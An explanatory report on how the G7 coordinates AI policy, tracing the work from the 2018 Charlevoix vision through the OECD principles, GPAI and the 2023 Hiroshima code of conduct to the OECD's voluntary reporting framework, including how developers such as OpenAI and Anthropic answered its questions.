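# How the G7 coordinates AI policy, and how its work fits with the AI summits

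## What the G7 is and how it came to deal with AI

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The leaders meet once a year, and their ministers and officials meet far more often, to agree common positions on the economy, security and other shared problems. G7 leaders made their first joint commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, and in 2023 the group wrote the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In November 2023 the British government started a separate series of international meetings, the AI summits, which many of the same governments and companies attend.

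The group dates from the first oil crisis. Six countries met at Rambouillet in France in 1975, Canada joined the following year and the European Commission joined in 1977, according to *France's action in the G7* (French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, 2025). Russia was a member from 1998 until the others excluded it in 2014 over Crimea. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Does the G7 Do?*, dates the EU's full participation to 1981 and describes it as a "nonenumerated" member, so the group is still called the G7. The presidents of the European Council and the Commission represent the EU at summits. The group has no formal criteria for membership, though all the members are wealthy democracies. In 2025 the seven states produced about 45 percent of the world's output.

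### How the group works

The G7 has no founding treaty, no secretariat and, as the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs puts it, no "official members". Nearly everything therefore depends on the presidency, which one of the seven states holds for a calendar year. That state sets the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit, organises the meetings of ministers and officials, and provides the staff and money for this work. It also chooses the guests, and in 2025 Canada invited nine other states to its summit, including India, Brazil, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. France holds the presidency in 2026, and the United States takes over on 1 January 2027.

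Under this arrangement, the group takes up and drops subjects quickly, since no permanent staff carries the work from one year to the next. Michal Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the G7's progress on AI largely to Japan, Italy and Canada, which put the subject on the agenda during their presidencies.

Each year's work is divided into tracks, each under one group of ministers. France organised its 2026 presidency around seven tracks: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. AI belongs mainly to the digital track, although it overlaps with most of the others. Under the ministers, officials from each government discuss subjects in detail in working groups, and France planned almost 60 of these for 2026. It also let civil society contribute through 13 engagement groups, which are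 separate from the governments' own negotiations.

Each leader appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the summit texts beforehand. The French sherpa is traditionally the president's diplomatic adviser, who is also the sherpa for the G20, the larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. A deputy, the sous-sherpa, works from the foreign ministry. Sherpas meet four or five times a year, according to *G7/8 Official-Level Meetings and Documents*, a list kept by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

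A text typically starts with officials. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) explains in *What is the G7 and how does it operate?* that working groups prepare the ministers' meetings and sherpas prepare the summits. Officials draft and negotiate a statement, which the ministers on that track adopt. The sherpas then decide how much of it deserves the leaders' attention and negotiate a shorter or more general version that every member can accept, which the leaders adopt at the summit. Many texts go no further than the ministers. Leaders can also start the process themselves by announcing a piece of work in a few lines and leaving their ministers to work out the details.

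G7 commitments are political promises. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, G7 decisions are not legally binding, but they carry weight because of the members' combined political and economic power, and other countries and international organisations look to them. No court can enforce a G7 commitment, and a government that wants one to have legal force at home has to legislate for it. The G7 can urge an AI developer to do something, but only a state or the EU, acting under its own law, can compel the developer to do it.

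These promises can still lead to action. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. France is a G7 member, so its ministry is not a neutral judge. But in both cases the G7 supplied the political push and a body with its own staff then did the work, a pattern that matters for AI.

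### From ministers to leaders: Charlevoix, 2018

G7 ministers took up AI before leaders did. Natorski traces the subject to a meeting of ministers for information and communications technology under Japan's presidency in 2016, and to further discussion under Italy's in 2017, when ministers issued a declaration in Turin. In March 2018, under Canada's presidency, ministers met in Montreal for a forum on jobs and innovation. They agreed a "shared vision for human-centered AI" and a list of best practices, according to a news report of the time, *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018). They were also worried about the misuse of Facebook users' personal data. The Canadian hosts' *Chairs' Summary* (2018) also records a task force on the future of work and up to 500 student placements in AI. The G7 thus first treated AI as a matter of employment, skills, growth and privacy.

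The G7 leaders met on 8 and 9 June 2018 at La Malbaie, in the Charlevoix region of Quebec, and adopted the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening paragraphs cite two ministerial texts, the Turin declaration and the Montreal statement. Nancy Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* dates the first AI commitments by G7 leaders to that summit.

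The vision contains twelve numbered commitments. Several cover lifelong learning, retraining, and labour market policies for people whom new technology might leave out. Others encourage investment in research and the use of AI by small companies. Privacy and data protection recur throughout. The last is a trade commitment to oppose forced technology transfer, unjustified requirements to keep data within a country, and demands that companies disclose source code. Six of the twelve mention women or gender, which the Canadian hosts had also included in the plans for the task force on work.

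The word "safety" appears three times in the vision, always in a list or beside another aim, and nothing in the text singles out the most powerful systems. Leaders undertook to "support", "encourage", "promote" and "facilitate", without a deadline, a sum of money or a body to check on them, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking such a commitment. The tenth commitment encourages voluntary codes of conduct, an early hint of the G7's later method, though only as a way to improve digital security.

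### The OECD principles, 2019

The detailed work of defining terms and drafting principles took place outside the G7, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries. All seven G7 states belong to it, and the EU takes part in its work. Unlike the G7, it has permanent staff, standing committees and a settled procedure for adopting texts.

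The OECD had worked on AI since 2016. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and government delegates turned its output into a draft in March. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

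The text has two halves. The first sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which also takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half gives governments five recommendations, on research funding, the wider conditions AI needs (such as data and computing infrastructure), regulation, skills and international cooperation. The OECD also agreed a definition of an AI system, which it revised in November 2023 to cover systems that generate content. The definition is, broadly, a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In a further revision in May 2024, the OECD added that people should be able to override,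 repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

Like a G7 commitment, an OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but the process around it is more formal. States formally adhere to it, the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out, and the responsible committee must report on their progress.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) records that the first Trump administration endorsed the principles, six non-members of the OECD signed up to them, and the G20 derived its own AI principles from them within weeks. Through the G20, China and Russia, which are outside the OECD, accepted a version of the same ideas. Natorski reports that the South Korean chairman of the talks steered them towards a text the United States could accept, but his evidence is a single anonymous interview with a government representative.

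### The Global Partnership on AI, 2020

Canada and France wanted an institution as well as principles. On 7 June 2018, the day before the Charlevoix summit opened, they issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), which built on the Montreal ministers' text. In October 2019, President Emmanuel Macron announced that the new body would have expert centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD. In May 2020, G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch it, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

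The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began on 15 June 2020 with fourteen states and the EU. The states were the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. GPAI's purpose was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through applied research (UK Government, *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD (2020) announced on the day of the launch that it would finalise the hosting terms in the coming days.

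The immediate cause of GPAI's later reorganisation was the need for a new hosting arrangement. The secretariat operated under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and members extended the agreement by six months. In March 2024 a working group gave members two options, according to the concept note for the reform (GPAI, 2024). They could keep the existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own AI work and keep the GPAI name, and they chose to merge.

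By then GPAI had 29 members, but Natorski describes long-standing strains over French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) identified much the same problems and predicted that the merger would bring steadier funding and give members more say.

The OECD (2024) announced the new partnership at a GPAI meeting in New Delhi in July 2024. Its 44 members were the 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Under the plan that GPAI approved, they all take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. A plenary of member governments meets at least twice a year and decides the programme of work, the budget and the admission of new members. It decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision. A steering group prepares the plenary's business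 but has no power to decide, and a yearly council of ministers gives overall direction. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups may speak in the plenary as observers. The partnership follows OECD rules of procedure, and a country that wants to join is expected to accept the OECD principles.

GPAI, which grew out of G7 diplomacy, was a separate partnership for about four years before it became part of the OECD's work. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, and its ministers met in New Delhi that month alongside an AI summit, according to GPAI (2026).

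### Frontier models, safety institutes and the AI summits

By 2023 governments had begun to worry about frontier models, a narrower class of systems than the Charlevoix vision covered. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, though the term has no fixed technical threshold. Since 2023 several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Some of these institutes now use "security" or "standards" in their names instead of "safety".

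Like the G7, the AI summits depend on the host government. The next one will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) counts it as the fifth in the series. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Geneva summit will fall within the American presidency of the G7. The United States also hosts the G20 summit in December 2026, and the G7 Research Group expects the G7 and G20 roles together to give the Trump administration considerable control over agendas and formats.

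| Date | G7 events | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Ministers adopt a statement on AI in Montreal | |
| June 2018 | Leaders adopt the Charlevoix vision | |
| May 2020 | Science and technology ministers agree to launch GPAI | |
| May 2023 | Leaders' summit in Hiroshima; the Hiroshima AI Process begins | |
| October 2023 | G7 publishes the Hiroshima code | |
| November 2023 | | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom |
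| May 2024 | | Seoul, South Korea |
| June 2024 | Leaders' summit in Apulia, Italy | |
| February 2025 | | Paris, France |
| June 2025 | Leaders' summit in Kananaskis, Canada; statement on AI for Prosperity | |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi, India |
| June 2026 | Leaders' summit in Évian, France | |

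## Agreeing a common text: the Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code in a little over five months, between the leaders' summit of May 2023 and publication on 30 October. Its digital and technology ministers had prepared for this work on 29 and 30 April by adopting a declaration on six themes, including "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance", according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Arab News reported that the ministers wanted common standards, for example on risk assessment, but accepted that their countries' rules on AI would differ. The final code kept both positions.

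### From the mandate to a first draft

At Hiroshima in May, the leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), a G7 working group was to do this work by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI.

The EU and the United States proposed a code days later. On 31 May, at the end of a meeting of their joint Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced plans for a voluntary code for companies that develop AI. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reported that the code would set standards on risk audits and transparency, and that the two sides would put it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal. The US secretary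 of state, Antony Blinken, said it would be open to "all like-minded countries". The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that both sides expected a draft "within weeks".

Over July and August the OECD secretariat compiled a stocktaking report from the members' answers. It listed their shared concerns, including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. It also listed the benefits they hoped for, such as higher productivity and better healthcare. The governments therefore had an agreed list of problems before they began to debate how to address them.

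The digital ministers met online on 7 September to review progress. In a statement that day (G7, 2023), they welcomed the OECD report, listed ten possible principles for developers of advanced AI, and committed to a code of conduct based on such principles. They called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society".

### What the EU, the United States and Japan wanted

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI with strict duties for high-risk uses, in April 2021, but the EU institutions reached a political deal on it only in December 2023. In May 2023 nobody expected its rules to apply before 2025, so a voluntary code would cover the gap. *The Illusion of International Consensus*, by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024), reports at second hand that the EU also wanted the code to track the Act's requirements, and that the United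 States resisted this.

American agencies were applying existing laws to AI sector by sector, and Congress was in no hurry to pass a general one. The Biden administration had also started to collect voluntary commitments from companies. In July it published the first set in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), along with a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". A similar international text would spread the American approach without any new American law.

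Japan held the presidency and needed a result by December, but it also had its own preference about how strict the rules should be. An unnamed official told The Japan Times (2023) in July that Japan was leaning towards softer rules, closer to the American attitude than to the EU's, because it hoped AI would raise economic growth.

The opening paragraphs of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contain the wording that let all the members agree. They state that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. The September statement had given the range of approaches, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", but the October text leaves it open. The G7 also calls on organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and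 regulatory approaches". A European official could read that as describing a stopgap before the AI Act, while an American official could accept it without promising any statute, since "governance" covers almost anything a government does about AI. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), published the same day as the code, said that the voluntary code would complement the EU's binding rules.

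### Consultation, publication and the December framework

On 24 October the Japanese Cabinet Office opened a public consultation on a draft of the principles, with a deadline of 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The G7 published the final text on 30 October, six days before the consultation closed, so comments that arrived after publication could at best influence later versions. Table.Media reported that the G7 had reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States.

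The final version differs from the consultation draft, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, in the places where governments were still bargaining in the last week. The eleventh principle changed most. In the draft it was headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", and organisations were to commit to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The negotiators replaced "controls and audits" with "measures and protections", removed the reference to harmful capabilities, and wrote that organisations "are encouraged" to manage the quality of their data. In the seventh principle, on labelling AI-generated content, they added "where technically feasible". They also cut systems that "violate human rights" from the list of those nobody should build, but kept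 systems that pose "substantial risks" to human rights. A few changes made the text stricter, such as adding evaluation reports to the information that developers should share. The texts do not show which government asked for each change.

The leaders endorsed both documents in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), called on developers to commit to the code, and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later.

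Ministers met the deadline. In the G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 1 December, they endorsed a framework with four elements: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects with bodies such as the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. They also adopted a work plan for Italy's 2024 presidency. Under the plan, the G7 would seek support from more governments, press more developers to commit to the code, and propose tools to monitor them.

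### What the code contains

The eleven actions are for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", for which the G7 set no technical threshold. These organisations may be companies, universities, public bodies or civil society groups.

Risk testing comes first and has the most detail. Developers should test a system inside the organisation and through independent outsiders, in secure conditions and at several points in its life, especially before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The G7 lists the risks to look for:

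- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems and critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community

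Action 2 covers vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and action 4 covers sharing information about them with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. Actions 3 and 5 deal with transparency. Under action 3, developers should publish a report for every significant new release, covering the system's capabilities and limits, the evaluations they carried out and the results of red-teaming. Under action 5, they should disclose their policies for managing risk.

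Action 6 covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats. Much of it concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Under action 7, developers should mark AI-generated content, for instance with a watermark, and build tools that let people check whether the developer's system produced a given item. Under the remaining, broader actions, developers should prioritise research on reducing risks (8) and AI for problems such as climate change and health (9), support international technical standards (10), and protect personal data and intellectual property (11).

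The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are easy to confuse with the code because they have the same eleven headings. The principles run to five pages and the code to eight, and only the code contains the list of risks and the expected contents of a transparency report. Both documents advise developers to secure model weights, but the code also recommends storing them in a secure environment with limited access and running a programme to detect insider threats. The code is for developers, while the principles also apply, where relevant, to those who deploy and use AI, such as a hospital that buys an AI system. In December the ministers issued a version of the principles for "all AI actors", with a twelfth principle on improving digital literacy and cooperating against new risks.

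### What the G7 borrowed from the White House

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Each of the eight commitments has a counterpart among the eleven Hiroshima actions. The G7 added the actions on risk management policies, technical standards and data, although the American text already mentioned standards under another heading. Some passages are nearly identical. For example, both texts include the remark that dangerous cyber abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", a phrase that fits a list companies have signed better than guidance governments have issued.

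| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies commit to internal and external red-teaming for major releases of models more powerful than any then available | Developers should test throughout a system's life. The list of risks now includes nuclear weapons, threats to democracy and chain reactions |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Companies commit to offering bounties, contests or prizes, or to including AI in their existing bug bounty schemes | Developers "are encouraged to consider" making such reports easier, with bounties as one example |
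| Content labelling | Companies agree to develop watermarks, other marks of origin, or both, for audio and visual content | Developers should mark AI-generated content of any kind "where technically feasible", and are encouraged to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |

The G7 thus covered more subjects, but often in weaker language. This is partly because a company can commit itself to run a bounty scheme, whereas seven governments and the EU were addressing organisations that had not yet agreed to anything. The G7 text also applies more widely, since the commitments about particular models covered only future models more powerful than those on the market in July 2023.

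### The choices open to a presidency

A presidency that wants a common text on AI has to decide early how much legal force to aim for. The G7 cannot bind anyone, but its members can promise to legislate or to join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, urged them to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* says voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The main argument for a voluntary text is speed. The AI Act took more than two and a half years from proposal to political deal, about six times as long as the Hiroshima code took from mandate to publication. A voluntary promise can also have some legal effect. Schildkraut and Millar point out that the US Federal Trade Commission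 could treat a company's failure to keep a public commitment as a deceptive practice.

Negotiators must also decide how detailed to make the text. A detailed text tells developers what to do and lets outsiders check whether they have done it, but it also exposes disagreement. When the EU drew up a code of practice to accompany the AI Act, the second Trump administration sent a letter calling it excessively burdensome, according to Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, which relied on unnamed sources. A detailed text can also require things that are not yet technically possible. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the report of an October 2023 workshop, argues that research had not yet produced the technical means that new AI rules assumed. This is a fair defence of "where technically feasible" in the action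 on labelling, but a weak one for the softer wording on data, where the main obstacles are commercial and legal. The Hiroshima negotiators settled on general duties with detailed examples, which give developers plenty of guidance that they are free to ignore.

The presidency also chooses whether to focus on safety or on adoption, meaning the spread of AI through businesses and public services. The two aims are compatible in principle, but summit time and space in the statement are limited. The case for safety is that dangerous capabilities cross borders and no member can deal with them alone. Adoption gives governments something to show voters, and small firms and developing countries often worry more about being left out than about frontier models. Adoption is also easier to agree on when one member dislikes regulation.

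### From safety to adoption

Canada focused on AI adoption in 2025. At Kananaskis on 17 June, the leaders issued a statement on AI for Prosperity (G7, 2025), in which they promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help small and medium-sized firms adopt it, meet AI's energy demand, and widen access in developing countries. Canada launched a "Grand Challenge" on AI in public services, and the leaders set up a network of government experts to support it. In an annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, they promised small firms practical guidance, exchanges of skilled workers and access to computing power.

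In 2023 the G7's usual phrase was "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. At Kananaskis it became "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and the word "safe" appeared only in the title of a 2024 action plan. The Hiroshima AI Process remained, but the leaders now wanted to use its results to build customers' trust, so that more firms would buy and use AI. The industry and digital ministers kept the focus on economic competitiveness and prosperity in the declaration from their Montréal meeting on 9 December (G7, 2025). Marconi (2026), in *From commitments to coordination*, sees the digital track of France's presidency as a continuation of this work.

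France brought risk back into the G7's texts on AI. "Promoting Secure AI" is the first of four priorities in the G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026, ahead of adoption, the energy and resources that digital technology uses, and the protection of children online. The ministers recognised that malicious users could use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The declaration leaves out two risks on the Hiroshima list, nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. The ministers said they would "initiate discussions" with the OECD and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

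The ministers' more complete work was on other subjects. According to Digital Policy Alert, they adopted a document on AI openness, which sets out common terms for how much of a model its developer makes available to others. They also announced a tool for small firms to assess whether they are ready for AI, and supported a set of principles on children's online safety. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) described progress on child protection after months of negotiations, but only a brief acknowledgement of AI's energy use.

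### How drafting goes wrong

The verb is the quickest guide to how much a text requires. In the Hiroshima code, developers "should" do some things, "are encouraged to" do others, and in places "are encouraged to consider" doing something "for example". Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their data and to respect privacy and copyright. It uses "should" only for complying with the law, which developers already had to do. For governments, the weakest verbs are "note" and "acknowledge". In May 2026, the ministers used "note" for several French papers on energy and resources. In diplomatic usage, this means they know the papers exist but does not commit them to anything in the papers.

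Deadlines also matter. The leaders ordered a policy framework "by the end of this year", and it was produced on 1 December 2023. The code sets no deadline for its own review, which is to happen "as necessary", or for its work on monitoring. The G7 commits itself to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, and the next sentence refers to mechanisms "which we may explore to develop".

Some sentences do not specify who has to act. The guiding principles contain the line "Appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported," but do not specify whether developers, governments or standards bodies should support it, or what counts as appropriate. A more specific duty would require each developer that endorses the code to publish a summary of its training data within, say, three months of releasing a model, so that anyone could check whether it had complied.

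Half of the Charlevoix commitments of 2018 mentioned women or gender. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) found no explicit mention of gender in either the guiding principles or the code, though their passages on discrimination and human rights could cover it. The code also lacks a threshold for risk. Under the code, nobody should build or release systems that pose "substantial risks", but it gives no measure of what counts as substantial. A developer whose tests reveal a dangerous ability therefore cannot tell from the code when to hold the model back.

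The published texts also show signs of haste. The final guiding principles still promise a code of conduct, although the G7 published the code on the same day. The paragraph on energy in the 2026 declaration still contains two closing square brackets. Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed, so the wording there was probably among the last to be settled.

### The charge of vagueness

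Critics see the code as the lowest common denominator of G7 members' positions, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs. Schildkraut and Millar read the clause on different jurisdictions as an admission that "no consensus exists on how to regulate even the most advanced AI technologies". They argued that a company operating in several countries gains little from the code, because it still has to meet the strictest law that applies to it or stay out of that market. They thought technical standards might eventually do more to harmonise countries' rules than politicians had.

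The code's defenders see the same looseness as its purpose. Before the G7 had produced a draft, CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, praised the planned transatlantic code because it would lay a common foundation without interfering with either side's own rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the resulting framework a "promising signal of international alignment". Christodorescu and colleagues dispute that the code is vague. They find it more specific than most statements of AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do, and they suggest that this helped companies respond quickly. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, declared its support within weeks. Inflection AI did the same in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praising the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United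 States.

The code's critics and defenders are partly talking about different things. The code is fairly specific about what a careful developer would test, protect and publish, but vague about the consequences for one that does not. The defenders are right that a stricter text would probably have failed in 2023, because the EU and the United States were so far apart on regulation. That explains why governments could sign the code, but it is not evidence that any government or company changed its conduct as a result. The early declarations of support are not evidence of this either, because several of the companies had already made similar promises to the White House. The G7 had no regular way to find out what developers were doing until February 2025, when the OECD opened a public reporting framework for the code.

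## Getting companies to report: the OECD framework

The reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Hiroshima code. The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

### How the code became a questionnaire

In the code, the G7 had promised only to develop proposals for monitoring. Italy made applying the code a priority of its 2024 presidency. The digital ministers took up monitoring in the Trento Declaration of 15 March, and their working group asked the OECD to find a way to track the organisations that chose to apply the code. The leaders confirmed the plan at Apulia in June, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

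Seventeen outside organisations helped shape the questions in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists them. Most are technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others include DFKI, a German research centre, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses developers' risk management. So the companies whose conduct the G7 wanted to follow had a large part in drafting the questions. This probably made them more willing to answer, but it may also have made the questions less demanding.

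The OECD tested a draft of the framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and no organisation from Italy or France took part. G7 members received the results on 18 September. Over the rest of the year, the OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication, design an online form and propose a brand for participating organisations.

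The framework opened on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit, with 15 April as the deadline for the first reports. At least thirteen developers had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. After another pilot with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. The G7 digital ministers adopted their declaration there the next day. OECD (2026) presented the new version as a way to bring in small firms, as well as companies that use AI systems without building them.

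### What an organisation has to do

To report, an organisation must develop or deploy "advanced" AI. This excludes almost nobody, because the OECD defines an advanced system in much the same broad terms as any other AI system. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, has reported twice. The main restriction is geographical. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisation's country must belong to the OECD or GPAI, or have adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This allows Indian companies to report but not Chinese ones. As of January 2026, it also excluded companies in several states that had declared support for the Hiroshima process, such as Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

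Version 1 had 39 questions in seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risk
- managing risk and information security
- transparency about AI systems
- internal governance and incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety
- AI for the public good

The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that filling in the framework would take three to four hours, depending on how easily staff could find the information. Organisations could share a Word copy internally, but had to submit their answers online and leave out anything confidential. At the end, they ticked a box confirming that the information was accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge.

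According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its secretariat verifies that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Answers can be as short as "not applicable", which TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, entered for several parts because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

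The OECD's website lists organisations that complete the form and commit to the Hiroshima code, with their logos, under the "HAIP brand". The OECD says that being listed is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* require a new report at least every 12 months, although the OECD's announcement of version 2.0 only "invites" organisations to update annually. The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it misses the yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. Removal on either of the last two grounds could be a serious sanction, but the secretariat does not look for inaccuracies, so it would have to learn of them from a journalist, a regulator or someone inside the organisation.

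### One action, one question and two answers

Action 1 of the code covers testing before and after release, including red-teaming. The OECD turned this action into several questions in version 1 of its questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. In question 1c, the OECD asks each organisation to describe how it "conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to decide whether a model or system is fit to leave the development stage.

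Anthropic and OpenAI published their first reports within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c in several paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who had access to several versions of the model over several months. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI also wrote that the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, had tested its models.

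In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered the question in one sentence that refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answered most of the other questions the same way. It answered a few directly, including those on how it trains its staff and how it tells users that they are talking to an AI system.

OpenAI's answer is more useful to someone comparing companies because it gives figures and names testers, whom a sceptic could ask whether they took part. But readers have to open a linked document about the model to learn what the red-teamers found and whether OpenAI changed or delayed anything as a result. The Hub may hold as much detail as OpenAI's report or more, so Anthropic's answer does not show that its testing was weaker. However, Anthropic can rewrite the Hub's pages at any time, and if it does, the dated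 report on the OECD's site will no longer record what the company was telling the public in April 2025.

Anthropic was not the only company to do this. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links, and that large companies did so more than small ones. They suggest that the developers under the closest public scrutiny could easily give more detail, but may prefer to point readers to existing documents because of that scrutiny.

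In version 2.0, the OECD split the question into parts. Reporting organisations now tick boxes for internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming and other methods, and indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part. They must also describe in their own words who decides on a release, what evidence they need and who has to approve it. These questions are more useful to readers who want to know whether a bad test result can stop a product.

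### Who has reported, and who has not

Published figures for participation differ because people counted at different times.

| Date | Reports | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First publication |
| September 2025 | 20 | Reports analysed in the OECD's own paper |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Reports studied by Bogen and colleagues |
| End of 2025 | 25 | The whole first round |
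| 2 October 2026 | 31 | First publication under version 2.0 |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 | All reports under version 2.0 to that date |

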